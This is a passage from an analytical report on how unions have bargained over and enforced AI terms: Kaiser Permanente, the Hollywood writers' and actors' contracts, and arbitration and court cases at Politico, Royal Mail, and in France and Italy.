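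The Alliance of Health Care Unions described the deal to its members in stronger terms. Its *Highlights of the 2026 Alliance-KP Agreement* (2026) promises technology that will "support—not replace—workers", a front-line voice at every stage, and guardrails against bias and unaccountable monitoring, but the approved text contains no promise not to replace workers. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the preamble expresses shared values but sets no clear, enforceable guardrails.

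### The strike and the 2026 settlement

The AI terms survived the worst breakdown in the partnership's history, which was mainly about pay. Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025. In January 2026 UNAC/UHCP, a union of nurses and other clinicians in California and Hawaii, began a strike that lasted four weeks by the researchers' count and five by Kaiser Permanente's. On 21 January the company moved all unresolved issues from the national talks to local ones. Its *Know the facts about the shift to local bargaining* (2026) denied that this broke the partnership agreement. The company also sued the Alliance and its member unions, and unions filed unfair labour practice charges.

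In March, the unions accepted the company's October offer of 21.5% over the life of the contract. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026), members ratified 52 agreements covering more than 61,000 employees. The researchers commend both sides for keeping the AI terms throughout. The terms probably survived partly because they cost the company little and left it in control of its decisions.

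But the settlement made the terms harder to enforce. Under Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *2021 National Agreement* (2021), a union could take an alleged breach of the national contract through several stages, normally of up to 60 days each, to a panel that included a neutral third party and made binding decisions. The 2026 settlement split the national contract, moving mandatory subjects of bargaining, such as wages and subcontracting, into local contracts and permissive subjects, such as the unit-based teams, into a new Partnership Addendum.

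Accounts differ on where the AI terms were placed. Kochan and colleagues report that they became an addendum to each local agreement. OFNHP (2026), a guide for members of a health professionals' union in Oregon, places them in the Partnership Addendum. UNAC/UHCP's *2025 Kaiser Bargaining National Tentative Agreements* (2026) lists AI as a gain, and UNITE HERE! Local 5's *Summary of Agreement* (2026), for workers in Hawaii, lists the AI language as new, but neither specifies where the terms appear. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since unions used to attach the whole national agreement to their local contracts as an addendum.

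A union can probably take a dispute over the terms to an arbitrator through its local contract's grievance procedure if the terms are part of that contract, but probably not if they are only in the Partnership Addendum. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), an unsigned version of the settlement for unions in Oregon and Hawaii, bars sending national disputes to a panel if they were filed after the 2021 agreement expired. The bar has no end date, though the two sides may have meant it only for disputes that arose during the months without a contract. The proposal also leaves the unions and the company to finish deciding, after ratification, which subjects go in the local contracts and which go in the Addendum.

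The duty to inform unions about AI used for monitoring is an exception. The 2025 text sends disputes over this duty only to the procedures in local contracts, so these disputes have the best chance of reaching an arbitrator. A union would still have to prove what "local practice" was. An arbitrator could do little to enforce a promise that technology will "reflect partnership values", whichever document contains it.

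The Partnership Addendum is also less secure than a four-year contract. Its initial term ends on 31 December 2026, and talks on how to "reconstitute" the partnership must finish by the same date unless the two sides extend them. If the sides cannot agree on a new term, the Addendum lasts as long as the underlying partnership agreement. If the task force is a permissive subject, the company may lawfully refuse to bargain over keeping it in a future contract.

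### Little sign of implementation

The company and the Alliance agreed to set up the task force within 120 days of ratification. The deadline would fall in mid-July if counted from 20 March, the date of UNAC/UHCP's *We Have Ratified Our Kaiser Contracts* (2026), or in mid-August if counted from 16 April, when the company announced that all the contracts had been ratified. The researchers' July report still described the launch as a future step, and by early December neither side appeared to have announced a meeting.

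There is some evidence of work on the local teams. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, published in September, reports that Kaiser is upgrading its project database so that AI pilots are visible across the organisation. The database could eventually provide part of the inventory that the unions wanted, but the upgrade does not show that a team has changed what any system optimises.

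The company's plans for the partnership itself are also unclear. In *Alliance union agreements ratified*, a message to staff, senior human resources executives Holmes and Peasnall (2026) promised to "modernize" it while keeping it "true to its roots". Modernising the partnership could mean giving the task force more authority or folding it into another committee.

### Responsibility without control

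Joining a decision early can leave representatives worse off if they have no power over the result. Suppose the task force discusses product A, its labour members recommend a trial of product B, and the company buys A anyway. The company can truthfully tell staff that it consulted their union. If the labour members learned the company's reasons in confidence, they may not be able to explain the decision. Nurses who dislike the shorter calls may then blame their representatives as well as their managers.

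This danger is greater because the company stands to gain from the representatives' approval. During the talks, union members argued that front-line staff would be more open to AI if people they knew in the union reassured them, and managers seemed to accept this. Such reassurance is valuable when the representatives have examined a system and won changes to it, but it could mislead staff if the representatives have only been briefed.

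A union that refuses to take part keeps its freedom to criticise, but may first hear of product A when it appears on the nurses' screens. For a union with a strong local contract, joining is probably the better choice, because it can bring what it learns into local bargaining and still file grievances under its contract.

The agreement could reduce the risk without giving the unions a veto. The company could answer each recommendation in writing before it signs a purchase contract, and labour members could publish their objections without the confidential details. Including the executives who approve technology spending would also help, as Kochan and colleagues recommend. Few of the managers in the 2025 talks had that authority, and some union representatives wondered who did.

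## Film and television contracts from 2023 to 2026

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA have each bargained over AI twice with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the Hollywood studios and streaming services. Both unions went on strike for months in 2023, partly over AI, but settled without a strike in 2026. In the 2026 negotiations, the actors closed gaps in their 2023 contract and set conditions on AI-generated performers, while the writers changed very little.

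### Writers' pay and credit in 2023

A rewrite pays less than an original screenplay, so a studio could save money by generating a rough script with AI and hiring a writer to rewrite it. The writers' 2023 contract removes most of that saving. WGA West's *Know Your Rights*, a guide for members, explains that AI is not a writer and that its output cannot be "literary material", the contract's term for the writing it covers.

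In an example in the agreement itself (WGA, 2023), a company gives writer A an unpublished AI-generated screenplay and asks her to rewrite it. The company must pay her at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra sum due to a screenwriter who starts without assigned material. The AI draft does not count as source material when the guild decides her credit. She also stays eligible for separated rights, which are rights in an original story that a writer keeps after selling a script. If the company then hires writer B to rewrite A's version, it owes B only the rewrite minimum, because B is working from a person's script.

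A company must also tell writers when material it gives them is AI-generated, according to WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA*. The company may not require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write, though it can require software that generates no text, such as a plagiarism detector. A writer who wants to use AI needs the company's consent, which it can refuse, for example because AI text might weaken its copyright.

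The pay rule is well designed, since it removes a financial motive and nobody has to inspect a model to apply it. But it depends on honest disclosure, and a writer who receives an outline under an executive's name may never learn that AI wrote it. The rule also protects only the writers a company hires, so if an AI draft lets a studio make a film with one screenwriter instead of three, the other two get nothing.

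The contract left open whether companies could train AI models on writers' scripts. It only reserves the right of the guild and its members to argue that such training breaks the law or the agreement, as the law firm Perkins Coie points out. Companies also agreed to meet with the guild at least twice a year, at its request, to discuss their use of generative AI.

### Consent and pay for digital replicas

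The main issue for actors in 2023 was the digital replica, a computer-made copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* requires a producer that wants an actor's help in making a replica to give her 48 hours' notice, or to tell her when it hires her if there is less time. The producer also needs her consent, in a statement that she signs or initials separately. It needs her consent again to use the replica in new material, with a "reasonably specific description" of the use. It cannot get consent for use in an unrelated film when it hires her, which is when she is least able to refuse.

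The pay rule is meant to make a replica cost as much as the actor. Suppose a producer hires an actor for one day at $1,500, which is above the union minimum, and then uses her replica in scenes that would have taken her three more days. The producer owes her another $4,500, plus residuals (payments for later showings of the film) if she would have earned them in person. The producer estimates the number of days, and must do so in good faith and with objective criteria. But an estimate of two days instead of three would save it $1,500, and the actor may not have the shooting plans she would need to dispute the estimate. Some highly paid actors get no extra payment.

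Producers may not use digital replicas to meet the contract's quota of background actors for a scene. Once they have hired that many actors, they may add replicas, for example to fill a stadium.

The contract was much weaker on synthetic performers, its term for AI-generated characters that look like real people but not like anyone in particular. A producer that used one in place of an actor had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The companies promised only regular meetings about possible payment for AI training. The contract limited remedies to damages, so an actor whose replica appeared in a film without her consent could win money through arbitration but could not have the scene removed.

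About 99% of the writers who voted approved their 2023 contract. Actors approved theirs with 78.33% in favour, on a turnout of 38.15% (SAG-AFTRA, 2023).

### How the actors repaired their contract

Talks on the next actors' contract began in February 2026, paused while the studios negotiated with the writers, and ended in a tentative deal on 2 May, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Much of the new AI language deals with weaknesses in the 2023 wording. The main changes to the rules on replicas appear in Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which draws on the union's own summary:

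| Situation | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A producer builds a replica from film footage without scanning the actor | Arguably not covered, because the definition required her "physical participation" | Same protection as for a scanned replica |
| A producer alters a performance but keeps it as "scripted" | No consent needed, and no rule on which script counts | Only a script the actor had received by the last day she performed the scene counts |
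| A producer uses a replica that someone else made | Consent needed, but no minimum payment | At least the daily minimum, plus residuals where an actor would earn them |
| A producer uses a replica to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from 1 July 2027 |

Before the one-word change in the second row, a producer could have written a new script after filming, altered the actor's performance to match it and argued that the scene was still "as scripted".

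Under another new rule, a producer that sells or otherwise transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for how that company uses it. This responsibility ends only if the buyer accepts the contract's protections in writing, including arbitration, and the union approves the buyer's finances. The union has 21 days to respond and may not withhold approval unreasonably. Without such a rule, an actor's protections could end when a studio sold its assets.

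A less useful addition requires producers to have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone. They do not have to volunteer the reason, and an actor on her first job is unlikely to ask for it. Almost any reason would probably be enough.

### "Significant additional value"

The largest change concerns synthetic performers, which the contract now calls "Synthetics". Before the talks, many people expected the union to demand what the industry nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. The tax would have required a producer that used a synthetic to pay a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios rejected the idea, partly because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical.

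The two sides agreed on a test instead. Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show this value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica.

The comparison with replicas makes the test much stricter. A producer might say that a scene is too dangerous for any actor, even a stunt performer. The union can reply that a replica of an actor could do the scene safely, and the actor would have to consent and be paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that replicas and synthetics differ very little in what they can do. If he is right, a synthetic should rarely add much on screen. He mentioned only a few cases where a producer might have a good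 argument, including a film about an artificial person.

The contract does not define "significant additional value", according to people who spoke to TheWrap, and it seems to leave open whether saving money counts. The union can argue that the value must be to the film, not the producer's budget, but a producer can answer that money saved on actors paid for a better final scene.

### From a producer's proposal to an award

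Suppose a producer wants an AI-generated hotel clerk in a thriller. An actor would need four days for the role and would earn $6,000 at $1,500 a day.

The first question is whether the clerk is a synthetic under the contract. To qualify, it must look like a real person without being recognisable as anyone, no actor may have the role, and no human may supply the voice. If the producer hired an actor to voice the clerk, it would apparently not qualify, even though AI had generated the face and body. If the producer had named an actor in the prompt and copied her eyes, the 2023 contract would require the producer to get her consent and bargain with her individually.

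If the clerk is a synthetic, the producer must notify the union and bargain before using it. The Association of Talent Agents describes a "strict notice and bargaining schedule" but does not list the deadlines. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, apparently even if it goes to arbitration, which would be quick for a contested case.

In the talks, the producer has to explain what the clerk adds that neither an actor nor a replica could. If the producer says the director wants a face no viewer has seen before, the union can offer unknown actors. If the producer says it wants to own the character outright and reuse it in sequels, that is a real advantage over a replica, which needs the actor's consent for each new film. The union would reply that ownership benefits the studio and not the thriller.

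If the two sides fail to agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages. It would presumably have to prove that the clerk was a synthetic in a human role, or that the producer had failed to give notice or bargain. The producer would have to prove the added value. This division suits the union because the producer has the budgets, the test footage and the emails explaining why the film needed an artificial clerk.

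The remedy is money, and nothing in the published terms lets the union stop the film's release or have the clerk replaced, so a producer could apparently go ahead without agreement and risk an award. The award can exceed the $6,000 an actor would have earned; otherwise, a producer would have little reason to obey the rule. But the contract doesn't set a minimum or a formula for any amount above that.

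The "Tilly Tax" would have cost the producer $6,000 every time. Under the new test, leaving aside legal fees and delay, a producer that sees a 25% chance of losing in arbitration would face the same expected cost only if the likely award were $24,000. At a 10% chance, the award would have to be $60,000. Until arbitrators have decided a few cases, both sides can only guess at the chance of losing and the size of the award.

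### Replicas and synthetics during a strike

The 2026 contract also protects the union's leverage. During a strike, if an actor could refuse to work, a producer may not use her replica in any way that requires her consent. Otherwise, a studio that had collected enough consents beforehand could keep filming with replicas of striking actors.

The published terms contain no matching ban on synthetic performers, so a studio that wanted to finish a film during a strike could try to replace the actor in a minor role with an invented performer. The studio would still have to pass the value test, but it might argue that a synthetic performer adds a great deal of value when no actor will work.

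Either rule could be hard to enforce during a strike, because the union would normally strike after its contract had ended. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA told members that the arbitration clause in its previous contracts had stopped applying when those contracts terminated, so the union could not arbitrate later claims without a separate agreement. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an actor whose replica appears during a strike in 2030 could be unable to take a valid claim to arbitration.

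### Training licences and the writers' 2026 contract

The writers' 2026 contract, WGA (2026), leaves their AI rules on credit, pay, disclosure and forced use unchanged. Its one substantive change on AI requires a company to give the guild written notice when it licenses scripts for training an AI system, and to meet to discuss the licence if the guild asks. The actors won an almost identical rule for recorded performances.

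Both rules apply only if the studio licenses the material to an unaffiliated company for compensation and the AI system is commercially available to the public. The writers' rule also requires that the purpose be to create new outputs. A studio that licenses its script library to an outside AI developer for $10 million would have to give notice if the other conditions were met. A studio that trains its own private model on the scripts or licenses them to a sister company would not. If an AI developer copies the scripts without permission, the studio has no licence to report.

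The contract requires the company only to "discuss" the licence, "including remuneration, if any", and does not send a disagreement over payment to arbitration. The guild described the change more generously, claiming in a memo that it had expanded its access to information about how studios use AI. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*, which quotes the memo, reports that the guild would be able to negotiate compensation in the meetings. The notice is still useful, because a union that knows a studio has received $10 million for its members' scripts can ask for a share in public or in the next contract talks. Confidentiality agreements may limit how much it can reveal.

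The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the contract summary "fairly light" on AI. The guild probably gave priority to its health fund, which was in trouble. It expects the contract to bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The writers' AI rules also needed fewer changes, because a rule that excludes AI drafts when setting pay works the same way however good the drafts become. The actors' rules depended on how producers made a replica and what they did with it, so new techniques exposed more gaps.

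### Arguments over the actors' test

Crabtree-Ireland's main argument for the test is that its vagueness will deter producers from casting synthetic performers. A company that casts one cannot know what an arbitrator will decide or how large the award will be, and it has to fit the talks into its shooting schedule. The delay would probably matter most to a television series that films an episode every week or two, and much less to an effects-heavy film with a year of work left after shooting.

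Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that another advantage of the test is that it lets the two sides discuss real projects as the technology changes. If necessary, she said, they can make the rule more concrete in the next contract. This is a reasonable way to write a rule about something the studios have barely tried. It also gives the first few producers and arbitrators a large part in deciding what the rule requires.

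Critics within the union think the studios will face little constraint. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, a trade-press report, describes their calls for tighter limits and notes that the union cannot strike over synthetics until 2030. Their strongest objection concerns the missing definition. Uncertainty deters a cautious studio, but one that expects to use synthetics in fifty films may be glad to pay for a test case. If it wins, every other producer can cite the result. The promise is also oddly worded, since producers declare what they "do not intend" to do. According to the summary, the union can arbitrate a breach, but a studio's lawyers could argue that an intention may change.

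The test still seems a clear improvement on 2023, when a producer had to notify the union and discuss payment but did not have to justify its choice. The union predicts that the test will keep synthetic performers to a handful of unusual roles, but that depends mainly on whether arbitrators accept lower costs as a form of value. A sentence excluding lower costs would have helped the union more than the general principle in favour of human performance.

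The ratification votes are weak evidence of what members thought of the AI terms. Actors approved their contract with 91.4% in favour, but Screen Daily reports a turnout of just 19.3%, about half that of 2023. Fewer than 18% of eligible members voted yes, compared with about 30% in 2023. The actors' vote also covered pay and a merger of two pension plans. Writers approved their contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA (2026). The writers' contract runs to 1 May 2030 and the actors' to 30 June 2030.

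### Enforcement and the Fortnite charge

Neither union appears to have announced an arbitration award under its AI terms. This may be partly because the studios have seldom tried using synthetic performers. Companies can also settle claims privately, and much of what they tell the unions about AI is confidential. The lack of awards is therefore weak evidence that companies have complied. In guidance updated in November 2026, WGA West still promised to "strongly enforce" the 2023 rules but described no cases it had won.

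The best-known dispute arose outside film and television. In May 2025, the game Fortnite introduced a Darth Vader character that could talk with players in an AI-generated version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the year before, and his family had agreed to the use. In its charge to the NLRB against Llama Productions, SAG-AFTRA supported the right of performers and their estates to license a voice, but complained that other members had earned a living by imitating Vader in games and that the company had replaced their work without talking to the union.

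The charge does not appear to have led to a Board ruling, so it left open whether a company must bargain before replacing voice actors in this way. It also showed a limit of consent as a protection, since Jones's family could approve the use of his voice but could not speak for the actors who would otherwise have played the part.

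## Enforcing an agreement

Few unions have tested an AI clause in public. The best-documented case is an arbitration at the American news company Politico, where journalists got two AI tools shut down about 21 months after the company first used one of them. At Britain's Royal Mail, local managers broke an agreement on tracking data, and the members of parliament who exposed this had no power to stop it. Most of the other known cases come from courts enforcing laws on consultation, information or discrimination, and show what workers' representatives can achieve without a clause.

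### Politico's two AI tools

The PEN Guild represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. In 2024, its members ratified their first contract, which included an article on AI. Politico had to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing an AI tool that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Any AI used in newsgathering had to meet the company's ethical standards and "involve human oversight" (contract quoted in Tani, 2025, *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*).

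In August 2024, during the Democratic National Convention, Politico first used a tool called Live Summaries to generate running coverage for the top of its home page. It used the tool again for the vice-presidential debate that autumn. One summary contained the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style guide bars, and credited political actions to the wrong people. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) complains that Politico quietly removed the errors without following its normal corrections procedure.

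In March 2025 Politico launched Report-Builder, developed with a firm called Capitol AI. Subscribers to Politico Pro could ask for a report on a policy topic, and the software wrote about 500 words from Politico's archive, with a headline and citations to journalists' articles. Staff tested it by asking what two nonexistent groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying for. The software produced a plausible report saying that the weavers were worried about data privacy and the plumbers supported a tax break on tips. Another report treated the overturning of Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, as something that might still happen, although Politico itself had broken the news of it in 2022. The product team later corrected this and some other errors.

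The guild filed its first grievances in August 2024. Only Live Summaries was in use then, so the complaint about Report-Builder probably came later. Talks with management failed, and an arbitrator heard both complaints on 11 July 2025.

Management mainly argued that Report-Builder did not have to meet the newsroom's standards. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*, relays Nieman Lab's account of the hearing transcript. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, agreed that he would not publish the faulty reports as articles. But he said the tool was "outside the newsroom", because product and engineering staff had built it and no editor reviewed what it wrote. Outside the hearing, Politico described the tool as a beta test and compared it to a search engine for existing reporting.

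Part of this defence is circular. The guild complained that no editor checked the reports, and the company gave the lack of editors as a reason the rule on checking did not apply. The comparison with a search engine is also weak, because a search engine returns articles that people wrote, while Report-Builder generated new sentences under Politico's name.

The oversight rule's wording gave the company a better argument. MediaPost's *AI Fail* prints a fuller version of the rule, which it calls company policy. That version covers AI that helps with "newsgathering, such as the collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information". Assembling a report for a subscriber from published articles is arguably not newsgathering. Another union could avoid this argument by applying its rule to everything the company publishes under its own name.

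The arbitrator ruled for the guild on both tools on 26 November 2025. He found that Live Summaries had gone onto the home page without human editing, that no editor had reviewed the reports, and that Politico had not given the notice or the chance to bargain that the contract required. MediaPost's account differs slightly, describing the live tool as under editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. Even then, the oversight would have achieved very little. Requiring an editor to approve everything before it appears would leave less room for dispute.

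The arbitrator also compared the tools with journalists, writing that if accuracy and accountability were the standard, AI as used here "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". This comparison is the part of the award most likely to become outdated, because newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. The findings on notice and oversight do not depend on the quality of the output, so Politico would have broken the contract even if every report had been perfect.

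### From the award to the shutdown

Politico's chief executive and its editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision; *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) prints their statement in full. But the award did not itself end the use of the tools, and the two sides negotiated over the remedy for months. In May 2026 the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. That wording suggests Report-Builder was still running six months after the arbitrator found it in breach.

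Of the 21 months, about eleven passed between the first grievances and the hearing, four and a half between the hearing and the award, and six between the award and the settlement. The contract had promised the guild just 60 days to discuss a tool before its launch. Even a quick arbitration would have come too late to affect the original Live Summaries coverage, since the convention lasted four days and the debate one evening.

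Delay also weakens the clause as a deterrent. The union's announcement mentions no payment, and if there was none, Politico kept whatever Report-Builder had earned in about 14 months. A company that expects to replace a tool within two years may decide it is cheaper to ignore the notice clause and lose the arbitration later. American courts can sometimes order an employer to hold off on a disputed change until an arbitrator has ruled, but generally only if the award would otherwise be pointless. That is hard to argue when the company can switch the software off at any time.

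A union could negotiate a contract that requires the employer to suspend a disputed tool or go to fast-track arbitration within, say, 30 days. It could also ask for a fixed payment for each day that a tool runs without notice.

Enforcement can be slow in disputes that don't involve AI, too. Oxford University Press laid off 13 American workers in 2024, and an arbitrator ruled only in September 2026 that the layoffs had broken their contract. According to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Oxford University Press Workers Win Historic Offshoring Case*, he told the two sides to agree on a remedy and said that he would impose one by November if they could not. Such a deadline stops an employer from delaying the remedy by dragging out the talks.

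The Politico settlement covers two products. The company can introduce another AI tool after giving notice and bargaining, and its leaders told staff that they "do not plan on being left behind". If the company complies, the guild will know about the next tool in advance.

### Royal Mail's tracking data

Postal workers in Britain carry handheld computers called Postal Digital Assistants, which record where they go. Software named Outdoor Actuals turns the records into a map of each finished round, with a yellow dot wherever the worker stood still and bigger dots for longer stops. In April 2018 Royal Mail and the Communication Workers Union (CWU) agreed that managers would use this information to share out work evenly.

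In January 2023, Royal Mail's chief executive, Simon Thompson, told a committee of members of parliament (MPs) that the company did not use the technology to penalise staff. More than 1,000 emails followed, mostly from postal workers, and many contradicted him. The committee recalled him on 22 February and made him give evidence under oath. The transcript, *Royal Mail and the Post Office* (Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee, 2023), records MPs confronting him with photographs from delivery offices. One showed a bar chart of how many minutes individual workers had stood still on a particular day. Another showed a whiteboard with workers' delivery speeds and the advice "don't get caught".

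Thompson accepted that the chart broke the agreement with the union and that the whiteboard broke company policy. His colleague Ricky McAulay replied that the MPs had three examples from 1,250 delivery units. Thompson also said that in three months and 3.6 million delivery rounds, the company had found only 16 conduct cases that referred to the data.

That is one case for every 225,000 rounds, but rounds are a poor basis for comparison because managers discipline people. Much of the pressure also comes before any formal case. One worker wrote that managers were calling staff into the office daily over their data. A delivery office manager wrote that superiors asked whether local managers had challenged slow staff, and wanted names. None of those conversations would have appeared among the 16 cases. The number of workers questioned about their stops would have been a useful figure, but Royal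 Mail apparently did not count them.

The committee concluded that managers had used the data in disciplinary cases and to discourage staff from stopping on their rounds. In excerpts from its report reprinted in Post & Parcel's *Royal Mail has systemically failed to deliver*, the committee noted that it could not tell Royal Mail how to run its business. It could question the responsible minister and make recommendations. It called for the postal regulator, Ofcom, to investigate late and missing letters, but not tracking. The Independent reported that Royal Mail blamed managers who had not followed its policy.

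The union's legal position was also weak. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it states that it is. Courts will enforce terms that have become part of a worker's employment contract, but a promise about how managers use a map may not qualify. A British union often has to enforce an agreement by threatening to strike, and the CWU was already in a bitter dispute with Royal Mail over pay and jobs.

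That dispute, which included 18 days of strikes, ended in a new national agreement, reached in April 2023. In *We Are Still Here* (2023), a leaflet for members, the CWU claimed to have won a guarantee that Royal Mail would use individual data only for supportive coaching. The union credited the strikes, while Personnel Today linked the promise to the evidence before the committee. Both probably helped, since the hearings had made the old practice embarrassing just as the company needed a settlement.

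The new terms are more specific than the understanding Thompson described. Royal Mail Group and CWU agreed that managers would not display individual performance data in work areas, compile league tables or track anyone in real time. Managers may use relevant data in "exceptional circumstances", after a serious incident that might amount to gross misconduct, and must then explain to the worker what they used and why.

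The ban on displays should be easy to enforce, because a photograph of the wall would prove a breach. The rule on coaching is much harder to enforce, because a manager who asks why someone stopped for nine minutes can call the conversation coaching, and the worker may struggle to show otherwise. Staff who discussed the terms on an online forum expected managers to do this. The same agreement also started a trial of a "my performance" app on the handheld computers, so the union gained limits on the use of data while accepting that workers would see more of it.

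The 2023 settlement also gave Lord Falconer, a former government minister, the job of reviewing dismissals and other penalties arising from the strike. CWU reported that in his first 26 cases he overturned 21 dismissals, upheld three and asked for further investigation of two. These cases concerned conduct during the dispute, not device data. The settlement's data terms give no outsider a similar power to cancel a penalty that a manager has based on a yellow dot.

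The tracking has spread. In June 2026, Royal Mail's parcel business, Parcelforce, adopted Outdoor Actuals to replace a similar system that it had lost in a move to new software. CWU's *Agreed National Guidelines for the Deployment of PDA Outdoor Actuals in Parcelforce* (2026) quotes an assurance that the technology "is not being deployed as a disciplinary tool". Read strictly, this describes the company's purpose and does not forbid managers from using the map in disciplinary meetings. The guidelines also rely on earlier agreements, and the 2023 terms already applied to Parcelforce staff, so staff have more protection than that sentence gives them. But all these limits apply to managers, and none of them changes what the devices record.

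### French tools launched before consultation

French staff committees have obtained quicker orders from judges who hear urgent cases. These judges enforce employers' legal duty to consult the committee about new technology, whether or not a collective agreement mentions AI.

A court in Nanterre, near Paris, issued the first of these rulings on 14 February 2025. A company had begun piloting several AI applications without consulting its committee, which repeatedly asked to be consulted and then sued. Clawdey's *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company*, an unsigned online summary, identifies the company as the insurer MetLife Europe and lists tools including Synthesia, which generates videos with artificial presenters. Management opened a consultation after the committee sued, but argued that the tools were still in a pilot phase. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended,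 and the company also had to pay a fine, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentaries.

Some of the applications had been in use for several months. *Intelligence artificielle*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the judge decided this had gone beyond a simple experiment and was a first implementation. According to the legal journal Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), the underlying question is whether an employer should consult the committee about the experiment itself or wait until it has results. The committee has little evidence on which to base an opinion before a trial, but if it waits, staff may already have reorganised their work around the tool. Another commentary, on Mondaq, points out that the ruling does not make clear how very small tests should be treated. It is probably sensible to consult twice, briefly on how the trial will work and then properly on its results.

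A judge in Créteil, another Paris suburb, went further on 15 July 2025. The employer, a press group that was evidently Infopro Digital, had told its staff committees that generative AI was not a new technology and was unlikely to affect jobs or the organisation of work. According to the French journalists' union SNJ, the judge ordered it to turn off every generative AI tool it had given staff until it finished consulting the committees, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day it failed to comply. The judge also awarded each committee €5,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. CMS's *L'IA suspendue* describes this as the first French ruling to rest expressly on AI as a new technology.

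A daily penalty gives an employer a reason to settle sooner. At €1,000 a day, Politico would have owed about €180,000 for the six months between the award and the settlement, which it could presumably have afforded but would have had reason to avoid.

Judges in Nanterre sided with a committee again on 29 January 2026. The case appears to be Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026), which concerns the technology company CS Group France. On 17 September 2025 the company told its central staff committee that it would introduce two programs, Cornerstone Skills and Napta. The committee asked the same day for a formal consultation, an expert and a pause. It sued on 21 November, and the threat of an order was enough to make the company stop the rollout until the court decided. The ruling came ten weeks after the lawsuit and little more than four months after the first meeting, much faster than American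 arbitration.

Twelve days later, a judge in Paris refused to order a consultation about Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* reports that the judge did not consider its introduction an important enough project. This is hard to reconcile with the Créteil decision, which also concerned generative AI tools for employees. One possible explanation is that judges are starting to look less at the technology and more at its effects on work, as the title of CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* suggests. Urgent rulings of this kind do not bind other courts, so the next judge could follow either decision. A committee would be wise to bring evidence that a tool changes people's workloads or replaces some of their tasks, rather than rely on the label "AI". CMS also notes that judges have been less consistent about the right to appoint an expert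 than about consultation.

Even a committee that wins gets only a temporary suspension, since the employer can switch the same tools back on when the consultation ends. The delay gives the committee some leverage, because an employer in a hurry may accept limits on a tool in exchange for an early opinion. The rulings do not show how often this happens.

### Hamburg, Bologna and Palermo

The German works council that tried to stop the use of ChatGPT in Hamburg also asked for an urgent order. Its employer had allowed staff to use the chatbot and published rules for its use on the company intranet. The court refused the order in January 2024. It found that the employer could not monitor staff through their private accounts, and it treated the rules as instructions on how to do the work, which do not need a works council's consent.

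In 2019, three Bologna unions in the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, used discrimination law to sue Deliveroo over the ranking that decided which riders could book shifts first. Riders with the best scores could book from 11:00 on Mondays, while others had to wait until 15:00 or 17:00, when the good hours had often gone. Riders who cancelled late or failed to log in lost points, whatever the reason. On 31 December 2020 the court found the ranking discriminatory because it treated riders who were on strike or ill the same as those who had simply not turned up. The court counted support for a union as a belief that the law protects.

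Deliveroo argued that the system treated everyone alike. But the system already made exceptions in some cases, such as a fault in the app, so it could have made others. The court ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the decision. By then Deliveroo had stopped using the ranking, so there was nothing to correct. The ruling could still deter other companies, and it gave unions a precedent against similar rankings.

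An Italian decree of 2022 required employers to tell workers and unions about automated systems that they used to manage staff. In the Palermo case of 2023, unions had asked Glovo's Italian company, Foodinho, how its system worked and were not satisfied with the reply. The court treated the failure to inform them as anti-union conduct, for which Italy has a special fast procedure, and ordered the company to disclose the information. The order did not change any rider's score. A separate Palermo ruling that November found the points system itself discriminatory.

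In May 2023 the Italian government narrowed the duty to inform to fully automated systems. An employer could therefore try to avoid the duty by having a manager approve each decision, even if the manager never rejected one. A collective agreement could keep a broader definition after the law changed, if the union was strong enough to keep the agreement.

### The cases compared

In the table, the two cases at the top concern negotiated agreements and the others concern legal rights.

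| Case | Complaint | Forum and result | Time | Did the system change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 2024–26 | No notice, bargaining or human oversight | Arbitrator; union won | 21 months from first use to settlement | Yes, both tools ended |
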